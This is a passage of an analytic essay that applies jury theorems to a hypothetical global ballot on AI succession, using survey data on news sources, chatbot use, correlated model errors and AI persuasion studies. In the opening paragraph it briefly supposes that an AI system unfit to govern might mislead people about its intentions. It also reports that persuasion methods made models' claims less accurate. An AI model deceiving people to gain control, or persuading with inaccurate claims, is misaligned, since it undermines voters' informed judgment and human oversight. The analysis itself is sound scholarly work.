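The old premise required voters to be competent in each state. Dietrich and Spiekermann's premise is weaker, and they note that it allows competence to be 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, provided the first is more likely. That is harmless if we only want to know how often majorities are right. But someone who wants to learn from a "yes" vote has to assume a tendency to competence both among the cases where succession would go badly and among those where it would go well. This is much harder to believe, because an AI system that would govern badly might have reasons to make people think it would govern well.

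The theorem also changes what we should want for voters. Under Condorcet's premises, education hardly matters in a large electorate, since a majority is already almost certain to be right when each voter has a competence of 0.51. Discussion may even do harm by making voters dependent. Under the new premises, discussion is one of the common causes we hold fixed, and what matters is whether it turns difficult problems into easy ones.

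Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, give an example with these figures:

| Competence | Probability before discussion | Probability after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Before the discussion, a single voter is right with probability 0.42 and the majority of an unlimited electorate with probability 0.30, so adding voters makes a correct result less likely. After the discussion, the figures are 0.58 and 0.70. Most of the improvement comes from problems on which competence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would help individuals but not the majority of an unlimited electorate, which was already right.

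The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that discussion can also spread a mistake. If a debate about succession persuaded most people of a false theory of machine consciousness, an easy problem would become a difficult one, and New Independence would still hold.

### Voters who are not equally competent

On any one problem, New Competence requires all voters to be equally competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls unequal competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. For example, a person with a competence of 0.9 who decides alone is right with probability 0.9, but if two people with a competence of 0.6 join and all three vote independently, the majority is right with probability 0.79.

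Unequal competence affects the limit less. In a huge electorate, the majority is still almost certainly right on a given problem if voters' average competence on it is clearly above one half. So a defender of a worldwide ballot could define easy problems by average competence and keep the formula for limiting accuracy, but would lose the argument that everyone should vote rather than a well-chosen few.

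One repair is to compare groups drawn at random from the same population, so that a larger group doesn't have worse members on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in their handbook chapter that, under Condorcet's other assumptions, larger groups then again do better than smaller ones. But this doesn't answer someone who proposes to select voters for their knowledge.

Another repair relies on the fact that we may not know who judges succession better, even if some people do. AI researchers know more than most about how the systems work, but some of them would also profit from a "yes". An observer who can't tell whether their knowledge or their interests would matter more might treat them like anyone else. The theorem for interchangeable voters could then apply.

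Interchangeability requires more than equal confidence in each voter, however. An observer may think researchers are exactly as likely to be right as other people and still expect researchers to be right or wrong together, because they read the same papers and work for the same few companies. He then considers it more likely that a thousand researchers are all wrong than that a thousand people from a thousand different towns are all wrong, so the voters are not interchangeable for him.

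If the probabilities describe an observer's beliefs, it also matters who the observer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a "reliable" majority is then a fact about what the observer knows, not about the voters. A supporter of succession may think the public is very likely competent on the question, while an opponent thinks it has been misled. They would get different limiting accuracies from the theorem, which provides no way to settle which is right.

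### When narrow majorities are usually wrong

Tendency to competence compares competence levels at equal distances from one half, and it is hard to see why real problems should have that symmetry. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a simpler theorem in which competence is *p* on every easy problem and 1 − *p* on every difficult one. Accuracy then rises with group size if easy problems are more common, falls if difficult ones are, and stays the same if they are equally common. They warn that this fails if the two levels are at unequal distances from one half. Larger groups may then be less accurate even though most problems are easy.

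They use the stability argument to defend the assumption that easy problems are more common. The argument is that someone who found himself wrong more often than right could reverse all his opinions. This does not support the symmetry. An economist who is right 74 per cent of the time has no reason to reverse his opinions. If he did, his competence would be 0.01 on easy problems and 0.51 on difficult ones, and the majority in a huge group of economists like him would still be right only half the time.

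In a large electorate, we could in principle check the symmetry. A 55–45 result shows that voters' competence on the problem was about 0.55 or about 0.45, depending on which answer is correct. Tendency to competence therefore means that majorities of 55 per cent are right at least as often as they are wrong, and so are majorities of every other size. The economists' large panels violate this condition because, although all their 99–1 results are right, all their 51–49 results are wrong.

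A government that noticed the pattern could do the opposite of whatever a narrow majority recommended. So there is a stability argument for the symmetry after all, but like the original argument, it works only where people later learn which answers were correct.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the economists' example is artificial because it allows a competence of 0.49 but not 0.51, whereas most distributions modellers use are symmetric in the values they allow. That is true, but it only reflects what modellers find convenient. A public could get familiar questions right by large margins and unfamiliar ones narrowly wrong, because slightly more than half of people trust an intuition that fails outside everyday life. That public would be right on average, but its narrow majorities would be untrustworthy. Whether the real public is like this is an empirical question, and an observer of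 the succession ballot would need a view on it before treating a 52 per cent "yes" as even weak evidence.

### A rate over many problems

Even if both premises hold, the New Jury Theorem describes how accurate majorities are across many decision problems. If a country settles a thousand questions by majority vote and the limiting accuracy is 0.8, it can expect to get about 800 right and may be able to correct some of the other 200 later.

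The actual succession ballot would have one set of news reports, theories and AI systems, and voters' competence would have one value. We can apply the theorem to that problem alone by supposing that no other could have arisen, but this returns us to Dietrich's fixed-problem version, in which the majority is infallible and we can't justify the competence premise.

An observer can still use the rate as his degree of belief about the one vote, but only if he knows nothing that distinguishes it from the problems he averaged over, and he would know a good deal that does. If he learned that half the voters had consulted the same AI system, he should average only over problems in which that happens, and voters might be competent much less often on those problems. He could keep adding details until no other problem was left in the average. A figure such as 0.65 therefore depends on where he stops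 adding details, and on whether a choice humanity makes only once is similar enough to any other decision for the same rate to apply to both.

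## Whether a one-time question has a correct answer and a reference class

Anyone who trusts a majority because voters are usually right has to say which questions they are usually right about. A court can point to the series of trials it hears. Humanity would vote on AI succession only once, and that question belongs to many sets of questions. People may do well on some of those sets and badly on others.

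Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also arises outside voting. An insurer estimating the probability that a particular man will die within a year can count deaths among men of his age, among smokers or among mountaineers. The man belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different figure. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) describes the general case, in which we can classify something in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

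Hans Reichenbach, who also formulated the common cause principle, recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer with millions of records can often do this. But the narrowest class for a vote on AI succession contains only that vote, which has no past records. We can widen the class in several ways until it includes some records, but Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which one to use.

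People usually think this is a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations face it too, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. His partial solution is to make every probability conditional. The man has one probability of dying given that he smokes and another given that he climbs mountains, and there is no further fact about which is really his. This works well for competence, but anyone deciding whether to act on a vote still needs a single probability, and Hájek concedes that the problem of choosing it remains.

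Choosing a reference class would be easier if humanity faced many such votes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. A government that held a thousand referendums could compare its predictions with the results and change its reference classes where the predictions failed.

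### Four candidate classes

Dietrich calls a reference class natural if drawing a problem from it at random represents a realistic or interesting kind of uncertainty. All criminal trials form such a class. This test works well for an institution that regularly faces similar problems. A vote on AI succession would be a one-time event, so several reference classes for it seem about equally natural.

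The widest reference class is all yes-or-no public questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it plausible that people are right more often than wrong over very large classes like this one. But how often they are right depends on which questions we count. Adding a thousand easy questions about whether particular roads have potholes could raise the rate. Dietrich assumes a finite set of equally likely problems to keep his explanation simple, but nobody has such a list of public questions.

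Electorates have voted on some questions about new technology, which are closer to the question of AI succession. In 1978, Austrians decided by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to open a nuclear power station they had already built at Zwentendorf. We can't score that decision as correct or incorrect, because people still disagree about it.

People's record of judging which beings have minds looks poor. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because of a belief that babies could not feel pain as adults do. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions, made the opposite mistake and thought it understood them. But we remember these cases because opinion later changed, and nobody records all the times people correctly judged that a dog was in pain.

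The class of irreversible choices is different because it groups decisions by their consequences, not by the kind of evidence people have. Making a decision permanent doesn't make the evidence misleading, and voters might even examine it more carefully. But they would have less chance to learn from their mistakes, since they couldn't undo a choice and try the alternative.

Whichever class we choose, we can score voters only on questions whose answers later became known. Those questions probably have better evidence, so misleading problems are likely to be rarer among them than in the class as a whole. A good score on them is therefore weak support for trusting voters on a question that may never be settled.

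### How the choice of class changes the result

Suppose that the evidence misleads voters on 10 per cent of all public questions, 30 per cent of questions about technology and 60 per cent of questions about minds. These shares are invented, as is the further assumption that each voter's competence is 0.4 on misleading problems and 0.6 on the rest. If votes are independent once we fix the problem, the majority is right with these probabilities:

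| Reference class | Misleading problems | One voter | 101 voters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public questions | 10 per cent | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| New technology | 30 per cent | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Which beings have minds | 60 per cent | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first two classes, the New Jury Theorem applies and larger groups do better. In the third, its competence premise fails because voters' competence is 0.4 more often than 0.6, so adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If these frequencies are the same whichever answer is correct, a "yes" from a huge electorate should lower an observer's probability that "yes" is correct from 0.5 to 0.4. The same vote would have raised it to 0.9 if the observer had classed succession as an ordinary public question.

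He could divide his confidence between the classes. With equal weight on all three, a third of problems are misleading and the limiting accuracy is about 0.67. If he considers only the widest class and the class about minds, a "yes" majority counts against "yes" only when he gives the class about minds more than four fifths of the weight. So a majority could remain some evidence even for a fairly pessimistic observer. How strong that evidence is depends on the weights, which the vote can't supply.

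### Whether people would notice that they were usually wrong

Dietrich's stability argument is that people who were usually wrong would notice and reverse their judgments. If that is right, it rules out the third class in the table. He thinks even the judges of an unlucky court that heard only misleading cases would eventually notice the pattern and reverse theirs.

Dietrich and Spiekermann note that voters must become aware of their incompetence. This can take a lot of feedback. A person with a competence of 0.4 who answers eleven questions and then learns the correct answers still has about a one in four chance of having got most of them right. At a competence of 0.49, he would need feedback on about 10,000 questions to have a 98 per cent chance of seeing more errors than successes.

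The public as a whole could notice much sooner. If a hundred million independent voters each had a competence of 0.49 on a class of questions, their majority would be wrong almost every time. Five wrong results out of five would be a good reason to distrust the sixth. This is probably the best version of the stability argument because it needs only a handful of answered questions, though people must already have voted on questions of the same kind.

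They also have to know which questions are of the same kind. A man might be right about 40 per cent of questions concerning minds and 70 per cent of all others. If one question in fifty concerns minds, his overall score is about 69 per cent, and he has no apparent reason to reverse any of his judgments. Reversing all of them would make him much less accurate. He can correct himself only if he keeps a separate score for questions about minds, and the stability argument gives him no reason to do that. The argument therefore can't settle the choice of reference class, because its case for competence applies only to classes that people already keep track of.

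Models of learning also depend on repeated experience. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, represent individual learning with logistic functions. A typical logistic learning curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Voters who decide a question only once would have to rely on whatever competence they had reached by then.

No AI succession has happened before, so voters have no track record of judging one, and the vote itself might not provide useful feedback. After a "no", people would not find out how AI systems would have governed. A terrible outcome after a "yes" might be obvious to everyone, but by then people might be unable to reverse the decision.

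Smaller decisions could provide some feedback before a vote on succession. People who let an AI system manage a pension fund or a hospital's waiting list can find out whether they were right to trust it, and adjust their views. This would help with succession only if people who judge such cases well also judge succession well, and anyone who assumes so is putting the smaller decisions and succession in the same reference class.

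### Starting from unknown competence

An observer may answer that he needs no track record. He can treat the voters' competence as unknown, assign personal probabilities to its possible values, and update them when he sees the vote. Romeijn and Atkinson (2011) develop a jury theorem on this basis in *Learning juror competence*.

Their argument begins with a puzzle about margins. Suppose every juror has the same known competence *q* whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, votes are independent, and guilt and innocence initially seem equally likely. The odds that the majority is right are then

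(*q* / (1 − *q*))ᵈ,

where *d* is the number of votes by which it won. The size of the jury makes no difference. At a competence of 0.6, a 10–0 verdict is right with probability 0.983, while a 56–44 verdict is right with probability 0.992, because its margin is two votes larger. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, an earlier draft, find this suspicious. A unanimous jury of ten suggests that the case was easy, whereas a nearly even split among a hundred jurors suggests that it was hard. By a standard statistical test, the unanimous vote is difficult to explain if competence was below about 0.79, and the split vote is difficult to explain if it was above about 0.61.

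The draft therefore gives equal initial weight to every competence between one half and one, and uses Bayes's theorem to infer competence and guilt together. The probability that the majority is right then equals the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for every juror and then one more time, gives no more heads than the majority had votes. This is 0.9995 for the 10–0 verdict (at most ten heads in eleven tosses), but only 0.884 for the 56–44 verdict.

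In this model, if the winning side keeps the same percentage lead as the electorate grows, the probability that it is right tends to one. A 52 per cent "yes" from billions of people would be practically conclusive, even for an observer who was initially sure only that their competence was at least one half. But as Dietrich argued, nobody can be sure of that on a fixed problem.

Giving some weight to lower values shows how much depends on this. Suppose an observer thinks voters are competent with probability *w*, which he spreads evenly over competence levels above one half, and spreads the remaining 1 − *w* evenly over levels below it. These views don't depend on which answer is correct, and he initially thinks both answers are equally likely. If 56 per cent of a billion people then vote "yes", their competence was about 0.56 if "yes" is correct and about 0.44 if "no" is. Before the vote,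 he weighted those two values in the ratio *w* to 1 − *w*, so his probability that "yes" is correct ends up at *w*.

| Initial probability that voters are competent | After a 10–0 "yes" | After a 56–44 "yes" | After a 56 per cent "yes" from a billion voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.88 | Practically 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
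| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Only an observer who rules out incompetence in advance approaches certainty. Everyone else ends with roughly the trust in voters that he started with.

He needs some basis for that trust. If he knows nothing about the voters' competence, he has no reason to choose one range of possible levels over another, and the choice changes the result. If he spreads his probabilities evenly from zero to one, *w* is 0.5 and he learns nothing from the vote, but if he spreads them evenly from one half to one, a huge vote makes him practically certain. If he consults voters' past performance instead, he has to choose a reference class, and with the invented shares above, *w* could be 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4.

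*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about individual cases in general. Interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to decide which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. For the succession ballot, these would include how easily an AI system could hide its intentions during testing and whether people with opposing interests had checked the results. Such considerations may be better grounds for trusting voters than any historical rate, but they are also reasons for or against believing the evidence itself.

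Romeijn and Atkinson also acknowledge that unanimity in a small jury may be "mindless groupthink" rather than a sign of an easy case. An observer who suspects this can start by giving more weight to competence levels near one half, so that a lopsided vote persuades him less.

### Whether the ballot has a correct answer

Voters can be competent only if one of the two answers is correct. An old objection to jury theorems is that political questions often have no correct answer, because they concern values or preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem, among the critics who suggested this. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Muirhead's 2014 criticism of Hélène Landemore's work on collective intelligence and Gaus's 2011 discussion of how Estlund decides which political claims can be true or false.

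The objection seems particularly strong for AI succession. Two people might agree that AI systems would be conscious, would keep humans safe and would fill the galaxy with contented minds. One could still vote "yes" because of all the happiness, and the other "no" because she thinks humans should govern themselves even if they do it worse. If no fact settles this disagreement about value, neither voter is mistaken, and there is no correct answer by which to judge their competence.

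The encyclopedia replies that jury theorems need facts about which answer is correct, but these facts don't have to be empirical. When a parliament decides whether to spend more on health care, the correct decision depends partly on normative facts, meaning facts about what is valuable or what ought to happen. These facts can also depend on human attitudes. Constructivists hold that people in some sense make moral truths, for instance through the norms they come to accept, and the encyclopedia accepts such truths as suitable. It requires only that the correct answer not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how officials combine the votes. On a constructivist view, society must therefore have settled the standard before the decision.

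Shared preferences can also provide a standard of correctness. In one of Dietrich's examples, a group has to choose between two day trips, and everyone wants the cheaper one. People may disagree about which trip that is, but one answer is correct because they all want the same thing.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that jury theorems can never apply to questions of value, but it doesn't show that the succession ballot meets the requirement. Societies have had centuries to develop norms about promises, property and punishment, but they have hardly begun to develop norms for comparing human self-government with the happiness of artificial minds. A moral realist can say that the comparison has a correct answer anyway. A constructivist has more difficulty, because if people worked out the standard during the campaign, their deliberation would help determine which answer was correct.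 Different societies might also bring different standards to the same worldwide ballot, so "yes" could be correct by one standard and incorrect by another.

### When voters answer different questions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it has no answer. In a presidential election, it may be unclear whether voters should choose the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Jury theorems can still apply, but only once it is clear which question voters are answering.

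The question on the succession ballot is whether the future would be at least as good under AI systems. Some voters would count the welfare of every being in that future, including AI systems, while others would count only humans. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" if every being counts and "no" if only humans do. Suppose also that each voter has a 0.7 probability of answering his own version of the question correctly, independently of the others.

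If 60 per cent of voters adopt the inclusive reading, "yes" gets 54 per cent of the vote; if 40 per cent do, it gets 46 per cent. Every voter is competent on the question he thinks he is answering, but the result shows only which reading is more popular. An observer who scored everyone on the inclusive question would find that those who read it differently were right 30 per cent of the time. He might conclude that bad evidence had misled them, when they had understood the evidence and answered a different question.

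A majority can fail in this way even when most voters read the ballot as intended. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to the inclusive question and "no" to the human one. The inclusive question is probably harder, since it requires some view about machine consciousness, so say that voters answer it correctly with probability 0.55 and the human one with probability 0.8. If four fifths of voters adopt the inclusive reading, 44 per cent of the electorate correctly vote "yes" on that reading, and another 4 per cent vote "yes" by mistake on the human one. "Yes" loses with 48 per cent, although it is the correct answer to the question that most voters were trying to answer. This problem doesn't arise if both readings have the same correct answer, but voters can't assume that they do.

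Many people would also take the question to be about what they want. Their votes can still be right or wrong, because people can be mistaken about their own preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, under plausible conditions, large groups are likely to identify the option that most of their members really prefer, even if each person considers only himself. If 60 per cent of people would truly prefer succession, and each has a 0.8 probability of identifying his own preference, "yes" gets 56 per cent of the vote.

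The result is less reliable if one side makes more mistakes than the other. For example, 45 per cent of voters might truly prefer succession and recognise this with probability 0.9. The other 55 per cent might recognise their own preference with probability only 0.6, because they have never lived without human control and underestimate how much they would miss it. "Yes" would then win with about 62 per cent of the vote, although most voters would truly prefer to keep human control. Even without such errors, a "yes" on this reading would show only that people wanted AI succession, and they could still be wrong about how it would turn out.

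## How far voters get their views of AI from the same sources

Even if the succession ballot has a correct answer and everyone reads the question in the same way, a large majority may be weak evidence that its choice is correct if most votes depend on the same few sources. Opinion polls can't show whether they do, because polls record what people think, while jury theorems concern how often people are right together. A 55 to 45 split could occur because people made up their own minds, or because a misleading report reached everybody and convinced slightly more than half of them.

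The vote itself wouldn't show the correlation between voters either, because that correlation describes how the share of correct votes varies across different sets of common causes, and a single vote involves only one set.

To measure the correlation between voters' answers, researchers would have to ask the same large group many questions with known answers and record the share of people who got each one right. Suppose that share averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The variance is then about 0.012, and dividing it by 0.24 (0.6 times 0.4) gives a correlation of 0.05. Some of the variation would come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from shared newspapers, but difficulty is also a common cause because everyone faces the same questions. The estimate would apply to succession only if people share their errors about it to the same degree, which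 is the reference class problem again.

### Bettors who kept the same bias

*Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of roughly this kind with American football fans. Football suits such a test because the result of every game is soon known. Over one season the fans wagered more than $20,000 on which team would beat the point spread, a handicap that bookmakers give the stronger team. With a spread of seven, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven points.

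The spreads disadvantaged favourites, so betting on underdogs was the better policy. The crowd still chose favourites more often, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage. Most of their mistakes were in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out.

The bias also grew during the season, although the fans kept learning the results and had money at stake. Simmons and colleagues think this fits a habit of explaining wins and losses in ways that reinforce intuitive choices. The growing bias is a problem for the stability argument, which assumes that people who are usually wrong will notice and reverse their judgments.

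When the crowd estimated the difference in points instead of picking a side against the spread, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. So the fans knew enough to do well, but an intuition about favourites misled them when they picked sides. They didn't need to get that intuition from a newspaper, so a survey of shared sources would have missed this common cause of their errors. Voters on AI succession could easily share a similar intuition, such as a feeling that anything that talks fluently must have a mind.

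Nobody can run the same test on questions about AI succession, since nobody knows the correct answers. But researchers have measured related things: how many people use a source, how similar the sources are, and how much a source changes its users' views.

### News about AI

News audiences are becoming more fragmented, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, which draws on almost 100,000 interviews with online news consumers in 48 markets (NewscastStudio, *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). More people now get their online news from social media and video platforms than directly from news organisations (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). This should make a majority vote more likely to be right, if the many accounts and channels people now follow make their mistakes independently.

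Even when voters follow different outlets, one platform can affect what many of them see. Press Gazette reports that Facebook, the biggest social network for news, returned to growth after a change to its algorithm made publishers' content more prominent. That one company's decision changed what many users saw, though they follow thousands of different outlets.

Many voters also still get political information from older media. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election. Television was the most common source of political information, used by 54 per cent, followed by social media at 36 per cent and websites at 33 per cent. The chance that two voters picked at random both used television is therefore about 29 per cent,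 though they may not have watched the same channel.

How far these outlets can err independently depends on where they get their own information. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study shows how competing newsrooms can depend on the same press releases, but it covers one country and predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may be quite different now.

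Evidence about whether AI systems can govern safely would probably be more concentrated than that. Only a few organisations can test the most capable systems before release, so every outlet that covers a test depends on the same result.

### What experts think, and what the public hears

Experts disagree widely about AI, which makes them less likely to lead voters into the same error. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The questions also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to some versions of succession.

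The wording of the question affected the answers. The median researcher gave 5 per cent when the question was about future advances in AI, and 10 per cent when it was about humans being unable to control AI systems. AI researchers are apparently unsure enough that a change of phrase can double their median estimate. Every voter would read the same wording on a ballot, so it could push their answers in the same direction.

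AI researchers and the public give similar answers when asked how soon AI systems will have subjective experience. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such systems would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 30 and 60 per cent. The public may have picked up the researchers' views, both groups may have watched the same films, or they may have reached similar answers separately. We can't tell which from the survey, because similar opinions don't show whether people formed them independently.

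The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. This gap is some evidence that the public isn't simply repeating the experts' views, although the sceptics may share a source of their own.

Disagreement among experts protects voters only if it reaches them. Even if two thousand researchers hold different views, a voter who hears only the one on television has a single source.

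### How many people ask AI systems

The largest recent survey suggests that people seldom rely on chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10 per cent worldwide, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call a chatbot their main source. Use is 17 per cent among the youngest group and 5 per cent among the oldest.

More people turn to chatbots before elections. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, 9 per cent named chatbots as a source of political information. When asked what they had used chatbots for, 32 per cent of chatbot users mentioned current affairs or politics in the run-up to the election, which comes to 13 per cent of all eligible voters.

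In two British polls from 2026, a minority of people had used AI in connection with an election. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes a survey of 2,005 adults, carried out with the think tank Demos around the local and devolved elections in May. One in five had used an AI service to find out about those elections, according to Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (2026). *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 per cent of people in Scotland never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election. Seven per cent had used one to help them decide how to vote, rising to 13 per cent among those aged 16 to 24.

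We can compare these shares with the opinion-leader threshold. Suppose everyone in a group adopted the same wrong answer and the remaining voters decided independently. The last column shows the competence the remaining voters would need to exceed for the majority to still be right.

| What people reported | Share | Competence the others would need |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is their main source of news (worldwide, 2026) | 1 per cent | 0.505 |
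| They used a chatbot to help decide their vote (Scotland, 2026) | 7 per cent | 0.54 |
| They use chatbots for news every week (worldwide, 2026) | 10 per cent | 0.56 |
| They used chatbots for current affairs or politics before the election (UK, 2024) | 13 per cent | 0.57 |
| They used an AI service for information on the elections (UK, 2026) | 20 per cent | 0.625 |
| They used television for political information (UK, 2024) | 54 per cent | None is high enough |

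The table includes television to show that how much people use a source can greatly overstate how much they defer to it. Broadcasters don't decide every election, as they could if people voted the way their sources told them to.

Chatbot users also seem to do more than copy the answers they get. The Reuters Institute found that 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, and 33 per cent ask whether a news source is reliable. Only 44 per cent of users trust the news they get this way. In the 2024 survey, people who had used chatbots for politics were about evenly divided on whether the chatbot had influenced their perspective, with 47 per cent saying it had. If those 47 per cent are right, chatbots influenced about 6 per cent of eligible voters.

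Distrust of AI-generated political information is also widespread. In the Scottish survey, only 13 per cent of people thought it was very or completely accurate, and 40 per cent thought it was biased. Distrust was strongest in the youngest groups, who used chatbots most. This distrust is probably the best evidence that voters would not follow AI systems as a bloc.

But people may be poor judges of what influenced them. If someone asks a chatbot whether a newspaper is reliable and the chatbot is wrong, the check leaves them worse informed. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original, so more than half of users don't regularly look at the source. The surveys also cover only direct use, and a voter who has never opened a chatbot may still be influenced by one through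 a relative who uses it or an article whose author did.

### Whether different systems make the same mistakes

If AI systems erred independently, it would matter much less that 20 per cent of voters use them. Their answers to questions about the news give some reason to hope that their errors are independent. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72 per cent of its answers, and each of the other three in fewer than 25 per cent.

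Demos found a similar pattern when it tested five AI services on elections. About 34 per cent of answers contained factual errors, including a wrong election date and an invented scandal, and reliability varied a lot between services, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. These errors seem specific to particular products. Many of them would mislead one voter about one candidate and cancel out across voters.

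The systems look much more alike when researchers test what they know. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better systems may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

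These percentages don't carry over directly to a yes-or-no ballot, where two systems that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure there is whether they are wrong on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because it treats fifteen models as a jury. Their majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the others outvoted it too often. Including weak models may explain some of the shortfall, but the majority of fifteen models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would have been right about 95 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent.

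Suppose a fifth of the electorate follows chatbots, split equally among those of three companies, and that the chatbots and the other voters all have a competence of 0.6. The other voters' correct votes make up 48 per cent of the total, so the majority is right as long as at least one chatbot is. The probability of a correct majority is 0.94 if the chatbots err independently, about 0.73 if they give one shared answer 60 per cent of the time and answer independently otherwise, and 0.6 if they always agree.

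People would ask models about succession in their own words, so answers to open-ended requests are more relevant here than answers to multiple-choice questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

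Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, but nobody has collected human answers to compare it with.

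The critics don't dispute that one idea dominates. In their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river, and the rest were spread over dozens of rarer comparisons. They also found that changing the prompt made answers more diverse. If answers about succession were distributed the same way, most voters who asked a plain question would get the same leading consideration, and only those who pressed for others would find them.

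Something similar may have happened in British politics. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a test in which the analytics firm Peec gave popular chatbots 5,000 prompts on political issues before the May elections. The chatbots mentioned Nigel Farage, who leads Reform UK, far more than any other party leader. They weren't necessarily endorsing him, and he was also prominent in the news. But a chatbot that reflects the news can repeat the same emphasis to people who thought they were getting a second opinion.

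### How far a conversation can move a voter

A shared source matters only if it changes votes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to AI models changes political opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which were told to argue for a particular position. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

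Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it less than half a point more persuasive. A large set of facts works about as well on everybody, so an AI system can move millions of people in one direction with the same material. If persuasion had depended on tailoring, voters' mistakes might have been less correlated, because each voter could have heard a different case.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and skilled people moved opinion. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

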